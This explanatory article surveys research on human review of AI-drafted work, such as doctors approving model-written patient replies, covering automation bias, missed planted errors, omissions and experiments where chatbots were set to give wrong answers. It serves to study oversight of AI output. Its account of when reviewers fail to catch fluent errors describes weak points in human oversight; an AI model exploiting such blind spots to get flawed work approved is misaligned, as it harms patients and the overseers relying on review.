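# Human review of AI-generated work: when it catches errors and when it becomes mere approval

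## What is the difference between checking a machine's work and merely approving it?

In human review of AI-generated work, a person reads what an AI system has drafted and corrects or rejects it where necessary before anyone relies on it. The system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write letters, code or legal briefs on request. Doctors now approve replies to patients that such a model drafted, and programmers, teachers and lawyers approve many other kinds of work. Any signature makes a named person answerable for the result. Approval is also supposed to stop errors, which depends on whether the reviewer would have refused to sign something wrong.

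Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, gave nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital 144 common patient questions, in some conditions with a draft answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One question, from a patient facing cataract surgery, was whether a needle is put in the eye. The draft's opening sentence was a false assurance that no needle goes into the eye, when surgeons do use needles for some steps of the operation. One doctor corrected that sentence and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

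Review worked here, but most drafts went through unchanged. When the doctors could edit the text directly, they changed 34 of 144 drafts and submitted the other 110 as they were, spending 28 seconds per answer on average. The drafts were mostly accurate, and colleagues who rated the finished answers without knowing how they had been produced judged 7 harmful in this condition, against 14 among the answers that doctors had written from scratch. Leaving a draft alone was therefore usually the right decision, even for a doctor who had read only the first line, so we can't tell from the count whether the doctors read those 110 drafts carefully or at all.

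### Four outcomes, and two reviewers who look alike

A draft is either wrong or sound, and the reviewer either objects to it or accepts it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Error caught | Miss |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm | Sound work accepted |

Researchers use several names for the two mistakes in this table. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call a miss "undercorrection" and a false alarm "overcorrection". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses "over-reliance" for accepting a wrong recommendation and "under-reliance" for rejecting a correct one. A miss that is still in the work when somebody uses it is an escaped error.

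In checking review, the reviewer is clearly more likely to flag or correct a wrong output than a sound one. In displaced review, the draft has replaced the reviewer's own judgement, so approval hardly depends on whether the output is right. The difference between them is how much more likely the reviewer is to approve a sound draft than a wrong one.

The overall approval rate does not show that gap. Suppose Anna and Ben each review 1,000 drafts, 100 of which are wrong, and each approves 900.

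| | Wrong drafts approved, of 100 | Sound drafts approved, of 900 | All drafts approved | Share of approved drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18 | 882 | 900 | 2% |
| Ben | 90 | 810 | 900 | 10% |

Anna approves 98% of sound drafts and 18% of wrong ones, while Ben approves 90% of both. Before review, 10% of the drafts were wrong, and 10% of the drafts Ben approved are still wrong. Approving nine in ten drafts at random would, on average, have done as well as Ben. The next person can learn something about a draft from Anna's approval but nothing from Ben's. Yet both approve 90% of drafts overall, so a manager who looked only at approval rates would think them equally strict.

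Ben may have been busy all afternoon shortening 100 letters that he found long-winded. In the two conditions where the eye doctors revised drafts, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of redundant detail and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. Shortening a letter may well help the patient, but it is no evidence that the doctor would have noticed a false statement in it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes much the same distinction formally. It separates how often people follow a machine's recommendation from how well they can tell when they should follow it. Psychologists who study detection use a similar pair of measures. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong from sound, and criterion is the general reluctance to object. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects every draft misses no errors but isn't checking anything.

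Checking and mere approval are patterns over many reviews, so a single approved letter, if it was correct, fits either label. The pattern also comes in degrees, and it can differ by type of error within one person. A doctor might reliably catch wrong drug names but miss almost every wrong recovery time, which means she is checking drug names but not recovery times. Because the difference lies in what happens to wrong outputs, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. Experimenters therefore plant errors, as Joshua Biro and colleagues did in 2025 with drafts of primary care doctors' replies to patients.

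### Not looking, not seeing, letting it pass

A miss can come about in three quite different ways.

A reviewer can approve a draft with a click without reading it, and the record can look the same either way. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain that already ended with a notice that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. The physician did rework this draft, from 103 words to 59, but the notice doesn't prove that anyone read it, because it was there before the review.

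A reviewer can also read every word and not see the error, because they may lack the knowledge, they may be reading for tone, or the error may be an omission. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) lists contingency planning, such as telling patients to call triage if they feel dizzy, among the elements that clinicians put into their own replies. A draft without that sentence still reads well. To notice the omission, the doctor has to have thought about what the reply should contain, which is a good part of the work of writing one. Such gaps are not unusual. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations in which the drafts often lacked clinical context.

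Finally, the reviewer may see the problem and let it pass. One of the Indian eye doctors read a draft that allowed patients to take a head bath one week after surgery. He would have told them to wait two weeks, but he said he left the error in because it was "not completely wrong". This was arguably not a miss, since surgeons differ on such intervals and a hospital may prefer that they all give the same answer. Still, he knowingly let the model's advice replace his own. Sharma and colleagues worry that doctors who do this often enough will adopt the model's defaults as their own, and another participant said that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". This worry is based on what nine doctors said in group discussions, not on any measurement of their judgement over time.

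All three look the same from outside, since each leaves an unchanged draft with an approval on it, but they need different remedies. A rule that doctors must spend a full minute on every draft might help with the first and perhaps the second. It would not have helped the doctor with the head bath, who had already seen everything there was to see.

### Monitors and autopilots

This difficulty predates language models. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described it in chemical plants and flight decks, where automatic controllers had taken over the routine work and left people to watch them. Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the operator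 cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator has no clear basis for judging the computer's decisions.

Bainbridge also cited laboratory work on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A complete log can therefore make it look as though an operator was paying attention when they were not.

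Not all of this applies to a doctor reviewing a draft letter. Unlike a chemical process, a letter can wait, so the doctor can in principle check every sentence. But that would take time, which the draft was meant to save.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues began experiments on what they named automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence oneself. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, from commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's instruction without verifying it, or even despite contrary evidence. In the reply to a patient, a reviewer who overlooks the missing advice about dizziness makes an omission error, and one who approves the false sentence about the needle makes a commission error.

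Their best-known experiment appeared in 1999, by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, under the title *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that displayed a message when something needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others.

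On the six events without a message, students who had never had an aid missed an average of 0.18, catching 97%, while students with the aid missed 2.44, catching 59%. Both groups had the same gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and 23% followed it all six times. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for those without. Automation bias is awkward to deal with because the aid improved overall performance but made students worse at handling its failures, which are the reason for having a human there.

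The obvious remedies also had little effect. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" on every instruction reduced omission or commission errors. Explaining the two errors to students beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, but Skitka reports that a parallel simulator study found the same bias in two-person crews of pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the 1999 result as a warning about the design of modern cockpits.

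In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that automation bias overlaps heavily with complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough, and that both stem from how people direct their attention. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. On this account, a reviewer may miss errors without being lazy or credulous, because the machine's good record makes it seem reasonable to attend to other tasks.

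### What changes when the machine hands over finished work

The aids in these studies gave an alarm, an instruction or a reading. The person still had to do something with it, and the evidence was usually on the same screen. A language model produces a finished letter. Any evidence against the letter is in the patient's record or the doctor's own knowledge, and the doctor has to look for it.

When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can check it by looking at the spot. Checking a diagnosis that a model delivers in prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez (2026) draws this contrast in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, and offers it as a possible explanation for the results of a trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone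 scored 92%. The physicians may have gained little from the model's accuracy because they could not tell when it was right. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, and the trial did not test it. The same difficulty would also make it hard for reviewers to recognise bad advice.

A careless human author often leaves traces, such as a sentence that breaks off or a name that changes spelling, and an experienced editor slows down on finding them. A language model's false sentences, however, are as well written as its true ones. The line about the needle was clear, grammatical and rather comforting. Bainbridge advised engineers that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a fluent draft with one wrong fact does close to the opposite. In the eye doctors' study, after the doctors had edited by hand, nine answers from six of them contained slips of grammar or punctuation or overly informal phrasing.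 A reader who took rough prose as a sign of unreliable content would have been suspicious of the answers a doctor had worked on. Sánchez found no clinical study that had directly tested whether fluent prose makes automation bias worse.

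## How many errors do reviewers catch in AI-generated work?

In experiments with known errors, reviewers have caught from under a third to more than four fifths of them. Much of this variation is due to the kind of error. Reviewers usually notice a misread digit if the right number is on the same screen. They are much less likely to notice that a figure doesn't fit a definition, or that a reply about a sick child misses an emergency.

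### Wrong digits, wrong cells and broken rules

In the largest of these experiments, Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that offers small paid tasks, and showed each of them ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the person had to decide whether it was correct. (Scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 those from the rest of its value chain.) The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, which let them choose which ones were wrong and how. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

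Everyone saw the same three tables first, which the researchers used to create a good or bad first impression of the AI. The researchers scored only the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure and three a correct one.

| Suggested figure | Share of people who objected |
|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelt, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong: copied from the cell for another year or scope | about 77% |
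| Wrong: broke one of the definitions | 31% |
| Sound: two of the three tables | about 10% |
| Sound: the BlackBerry table | 79% |

The 10% is estimated from the other rates and an overall accuracy of about 67%. With misspelt and misplaced figures, people were checking the suggestions, since they objected to roughly eight in ten wrong ones and one in ten correct ones.

Reviewers did poorly when they had to apply a definition. The rules appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. For instance, a value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. Still, 69% accepted a figure that broke one of the rules. The BlackBerry figure was correct, but 79% rejected it. To see that it was correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased energy. People therefore rejected the correct figure more often than the wrong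 one, but this compares only two tables, and Beck and colleagues concede that the BlackBerry report was a poor choice for people without training. Some of the 31% who rejected the wrong figure may have done so by luck, so even that share may overstate how many understood the definition.

Experts have the same trouble outside their own subject. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve people with teaching experience to rate twelve educational videos, first alone and then with the help of an AI system that also rates such videos. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video alone. One mentioned lacking the knowledge to judge it.

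### Pay, first impressions and the trouble of objecting

Beck and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy made no meaningful difference. They offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate more effort. Or participants may already have been doing what they could, and missed errors because they lacked the necessary knowledge, such as how to count the emissions from purchased energy.

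First impressions had no clear effect either. The AI got the first three tables right for half of the participants and all three wrong for the other half, yet both groups treated the remaining seven much alike. This is a little surprising, because in research on autopilots a machine's good record made people less watchful. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may arrive with a firm opinion of AI that three tables can't shift, or that they may judge each table afresh. The experiment was too short to show how a doctor would review drafts after approving several hundred good ones.

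The third change was to the amount of work needed to reject a figure. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value. Beck and colleagues stress in their abstract that those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The participants who had to type also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68% against 66%. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

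The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to object, but it did not clearly change their ability to tell correct figures from incorrect ones. Whether a team should worry depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false alarm wastes a minute and a miss sends a patient the wrong dose, extra reluctance does more harm than good, even if overall accuracy stays the same. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group flags.

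Participants with a low opinion of AI performed better. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors. They also raised more false alarms, but they were more accurate overall, and the link remained after statistical controls. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait common among sceptics may explain the difference. Participants who had never taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed about as well as those who liked AI. A company that hires reviewers the usual way will probably get more people like these than sceptics.

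### Doctors who edited the draft and left the error in

A doctor who reviews a reply to a patient often lacks the evidence that the people checking emissions figures had on their screens. In a 2025 experiment by Joshua Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a serious error.

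Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in the four drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

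Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, according to a summary by Epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and one of the 20 dealt with all four. Only five flagged the problem with the child's diagnosis. The results don't support ranking the four errors by difficulty, because the best and worst results differ by two doctors.

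Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors submitted each erroneous draft without any edits, while 65% to 75% missed the error. So for each of the four drafts, at least four doctors changed something but left the error unresolved. Some of them may have edited the faulty passage without correcting it. Others presumably improved the wording without questioning the medical content.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, which would be consistent with older research on complacency. But the experiment could not test this idea because every doctor saw the same proportion of errors. Beck and colleagues found no such effect over their three opening tables.

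### Noticing an error without changing anything

Biro's team judged the doctors by what they sent, so the results can't show whether a doctor missed an error or noticed it and left it in. The second part of the *EduPanel* experiment separates noticing an error from acting on it.

The twelve experts first scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pace, without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own. Dong and colleagues had told the experts that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores rather than copy them. The researchers did not mention that they had planted errors among the scores, each at least two points away from the AI's actual score. The analysis compared 26 of these errors with 80 unaltered scores that were sound.

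The experts gave the planted errors an average agreement of 2.73 and the sound scores 3.85. Dong and colleagues report this separation as an "area under the curve", or AUC, of 0.77. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of a planted error is lower than a randomly chosen rating of a sound score, with ties counted as half. Experts who could not tell the two apart would reach 0.5, and experts who always rated the sound scores higher would reach 1.

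Despite an AUC of 0.77, the experts were neutral or favourable towards more than half of the planted errors. If we count an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as an objection, they objected to 44% of the errors and 10% of the sound scores. They did check the scores, since they were over four times as likely to object when the AI was wrong. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. These errors were fairly catchable, because the researchers had excluded any that a viewer could not verify from the video.

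One weakness is that a single researcher set the reference scores, partly with the AI's comments in view. The result doesn't seem to depend on this, because the AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 with four other ways of setting the reference, each based on the experts' own blind ratings.

The experts' revisions are harder to interpret. Experts changed their own score in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a sound score. An expert who had already scored the video accurately was right to change nothing after seeing a bad score from the AI, so an unchanged score is not a missed error in the way that a faulty letter sent by a doctor is. The two revision rates are so close that the revisions alone give little sign that the experts could tell good scores from bad. When experts did revise after a planted error, 17% of the revised scores moved towards it.

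### Errors of omission

Almost all of these examples concern something wrong on the page, but AI-written medical notes more often leave something out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three published audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. They also audited three commercial products that write up consultations from a recording. Two described physical examinations in consultations held by telephone, an error that a doctor who took the call could spot immediately. But the largest group of failures was wrong or missing allergy and medication information, and nothing in a note shows that an allergy has been left out.

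In legal drafting, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers cannot fulfill their duty by reviewing a tool's output, even in principle. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a database. But if the draft leaves out the precedent that decides the case, then "Nothing in the output points to what is absent", and the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to do.

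Reviewers can catch omissions when they have the source next to the draft. The message about the sick child described the symptoms, so a doctor who read it carefully had a good chance of seeing what the reply lacked. Fox and colleagues report that Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. In tests by Fox and colleagues, AI models that check medical notes were fairly good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but did little better than chance on omissions. Fox and colleagues infer that difficulty detecting omissions is a weakness of machine checkers rather than of review in general.

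An experiment with four errors and 20 doctors is weak evidence for this. The doctors were poor at catching both kinds of error, and an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate difference between the two kinds. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, says the opposite, that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. *CARE* (2026), a very small study, also suggests this. Three clinicians read AI summaries alongside the source documents and highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summaries. When software also flagged possible omissions, all three highlighted more true omissions themselves. They had therefore been overlooking some without the flags, even though finding omissions was their assigned task.

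An experimenter who counts every missing detail as a miss will make reviewers look worse than they are, because some omissions hardly matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked with the drafts removed the fabrication, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. As for the omissions, 21 of 36 notes that doctors had written by hand about the same cases left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the items mattered little, which is reasonable, though doctors can also share a habit of leaving out things that matter.

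### When the task is to find errors

Reviewers do much better when finding errors is their only task. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted up to seven errors into each report and asked four radiologists to log every error they found. The radiologists did not know how many errors each report contained.

| Errors inserted in the report | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
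| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

In 32 readings of clean reports, the radiologists logged only three errors, so they were not just marking everything that looked odd. These figures are totals, not catch rates, because a logged error may not be one that the researchers inserted. But at the top of the range, the radiologists logged 4.2 errors where there were at least five, so they missed some even there.

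The researchers meant every inserted error to be clinically significant, but the same radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. A doctor approving a real report might notice such a finding and let it stand, and researchers who checked only the final text would count it as a missed error.

Reviewers catch more errors when they are told which types to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged AI answers to scholarly questions, which often contained invented citations. The experts knew the field but did not think to check whether the references existed, so they rarely noticed the invented ones without prompting. One did so by chance, after seeing mistakes in their own name. Once they had a list of possible error types, five of the ten identified false citation details. Some of the gain may be due to extra attention,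 because the list came with a second, more structured evaluation.

Knowing what to look for doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors either. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* includes a proofreading test on 100 reports with 64 errors. Some errors swapped left and right, a plainly visible one-word mistake that can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong knee. Two residents (doctors still in specialist training) found 39% and 28% of these swaps, and an AI model found 94%.

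### The missing comparison with human work

Reviewers tend to catch errors that are large, appear near the evidence against them, and fall within the reviewer's knowledge. This pattern is not specific to AI, and editors of human manuscripts would probably recognise it. To measure the effect of AI authorship, an experiment would have to plant the same errors in AI and human drafts and compare how often reviewers miss them.

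Most of these studies had no such comparison. Beck and colleagues say they could not include a group that worked without suggestions. The doctors in Biro's study reviewed only AI drafts. Dong and colleagues collected unaided ratings first, but none of their participants reviewed a human colleague's scores.

The closest thing to a baseline is a proofreading experiment by Gertz and colleagues, described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. They seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Biro's doctors caught only about a third, but this does not show that AI caused the difference, because the radiologists had been looking for errors while the primary care doctors were answering messages.

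In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and reported 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. These counts don't show what share of the errors the raters caught, because nobody had planted the errors and we don't know how many there were. If the AI summaries contained twice as many errors as the clinicians' summaries, the raters caught about half as large a share of them.

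In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with the same wrong score, with the score labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The experiment isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't capture other ways a real AI draft differs from a colleague's, including how it reads and the kinds of mistakes it contains.

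Doctors' answers with AI drafts can also be compared with their answers without them. The Indian eye doctors, for instance, produced fewer harmful answers with drafts than without. A clinic could therefore miss many of the errors in its drafts and still send safer answers than before. Biro's result doesn't show whether this would happen in primary care, because his team did not ask a similar group of doctors to answer the same 18 messages without drafts. Some of those doctors might also have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

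## Does a wrong machine answer replace the reviewer's own judgement?

A doctor who sends a faulty AI draft might have made the same mistake alone, or she might have given up a right answer she would have reached without it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need results for the same task without AI, with a correct AI answer and with a wrong one. If people do worse with the wrong answer than without AI, some of them have abandoned a correct judgement. The results with a correct answer show how much AI helps when it is right. An experiment that only compares correct with wrong AI answers can't separate this gain from the loss.

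In experiments that included people working alone, most groups gave 30% to 60% fewer right answers when the advice was wrong than they would have given without it. But experts also ignore much correct advice, sometimes in the same experiment.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions beforehand. The seven puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

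In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a chatbot, GPT-4o, shown next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gives the right answer if asked | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gives the wrong answer if asked | 31.5% |

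The right answer therefore added 25 points and the wrong one took away 14 (15 in the abstract). With wrong advice, people solved about 30% fewer puzzles than they would have alone. These figures include everyone who had the chatbot, although people opened it for only slightly more than half of the puzzles. The loss was probably larger among those who opened it.

Some accounts of this work say that people followed 80% of the wrong answers, and others say 73%. Both figures count only the puzzles where somebody opened the chat and got a wrong answer. The 80% comes from the first experiment, and the 73% comes from all three, including the groups with a time limit or extra pay. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed the wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

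Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers people gave. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people without a chatbot failed more than half of the puzzles. Some people who followed the chatbot had presumably already thought of the same answer and took its agreement as confirmation. The 14-point fall is a better measure of displaced judgement than the 80%, because it excludes mistakes people would have made anyway.

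People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 out of 100 against 65 for those without it, and their confidence did not clearly drop as they received more wrong answers. Reviewers may therefore get little warning of errors from how certain they feel. Confidence is still of some use, because when Shaw and Nave asked about it after each puzzle in the third experiment, people were more often right when they felt surer.

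### A time limit, and pay with feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the time limit cut their success rate from 47% to 33%. But they followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and then solve the puzzle themselves.

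In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones (92% against 88%). They had become better at telling good advice from bad, since a general reluctance to follow the chatbot would also have made them accept fewer correct answers.

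The same group also did much better without AI.

| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot wrong if asked | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42% | 31% | 28% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64% | 46% | 29% |

Wrong advice still hurt people's performance about as much as before, compared with how they did alone. The figures without the chatbot are rough because each person solved only one puzzle that way, but they suggest that the bonus and feedback mainly improved people's general reasoning rather than protecting them from the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus without feedback and found no meaningful improvement. A doctor who approves a letter rarely gets such immediate feedback on whether it was right.

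People were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test. The result on trust fits Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics made better reviewers.

### How much a puzzle resembles a draft

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Dolan (2026) quotes Shaw warning other researchers that showing people an AI-generated answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a chatbot. Someone who opens a chat has asked for help and may be inclined to accept it, whereas a reviewer gets the draft whether or not they want it, often before forming their own view.

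Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether this matters by comparing the two situations in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so people had nothing to gain by deferring to it.

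When people could ask for the AI's answer, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 32% to 2%. In a further experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share fell from 35% to 1%. Even when a wrong answer cost ten cents and declining cost nothing, people who were shown the AI's answer automatically declined only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without AI. Whether people choose to consult the AI therefore seems to matter less than one might expect.

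Some people also gave up answers they would have got right. In the experiment where people could ask for advice, they answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and 11% with it when no money was at stake. For reviewers, though, no longer saying "I don't know" may be the more serious problem. A doctor who isn't sure whether a draft's vaccination advice is current ought to look it up or ask a colleague, but she will do neither if the draft has removed her doubt.

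Neither experiment can be used to predict how well people will review letters to patients. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half of the time, and the AI in the film experiments nearly always, whereas most drafts are right. A wrong answer to a puzzle is also wrong as a whole, while a letter may contain one false sentence among twenty true ones. And reviewers have to judge an answer, not produce one as the puzzle solvers did. But the experiments do show that people who could have answered correctly sometimes fail to when a wrong answer is available.

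### Radiologists with false findings

Radiologists are more like reviewers, because their job is to judge images and the machine's suggestion is one more thing to assess. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

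| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, specifies that the figure of roughly 80% in the first column was the radiologists' accuracy under correct advice. It is therefore not their normal performance, though Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" from the first figure to the second. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers is comparable to the 40-point gap between right and wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, not to the 14-point fall. Correct suggestions account for some of the 60 points, but we can't say how much. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems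 in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, made the missing comparison between reviewers' judgements with and without a machine's answer. Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The software's actual output for ten of the scans included a false finding, such as a harmless loop in a blood vessel marked as a possible aneurysm. When using the software, the radiologists had to look at its markings first, much as a reviewer starts from a draft.

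Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain in 63% of their ratings that the falsely marked spots contained no aneurysm. With it, this share dropped to 23%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of the 30 ratings instead of nine. Among the three moderately experienced radiologists, the share fell from 60% to 47%, which could be chance. Among the three very experienced radiologists, it stayed at 63%.

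Unlike the mammography experiment, this one found no effect on the most experienced readers, but three people are too few to show that experience protects against it. Some of the drop also came from mild changes, in which ratings moved only from "certainly not" to "likely not". The inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. Most of the radiologists' comments favoured accepting some unnecessary scans in order to find more aneurysms, since missing one can do more harm.

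### Experts who ignored good advice

Unlike the people in the studies above, who relied on AI too much, those in the largest of these radiology experiments relied on it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various problems on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own 18% closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate.

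The average combines gains and losses. The AI's estimates improved the judgements of radiologists who were unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a problem was absent. The estimates also helped when the AI gave a very low probability of a problem, but did harm when it gave a middling one.

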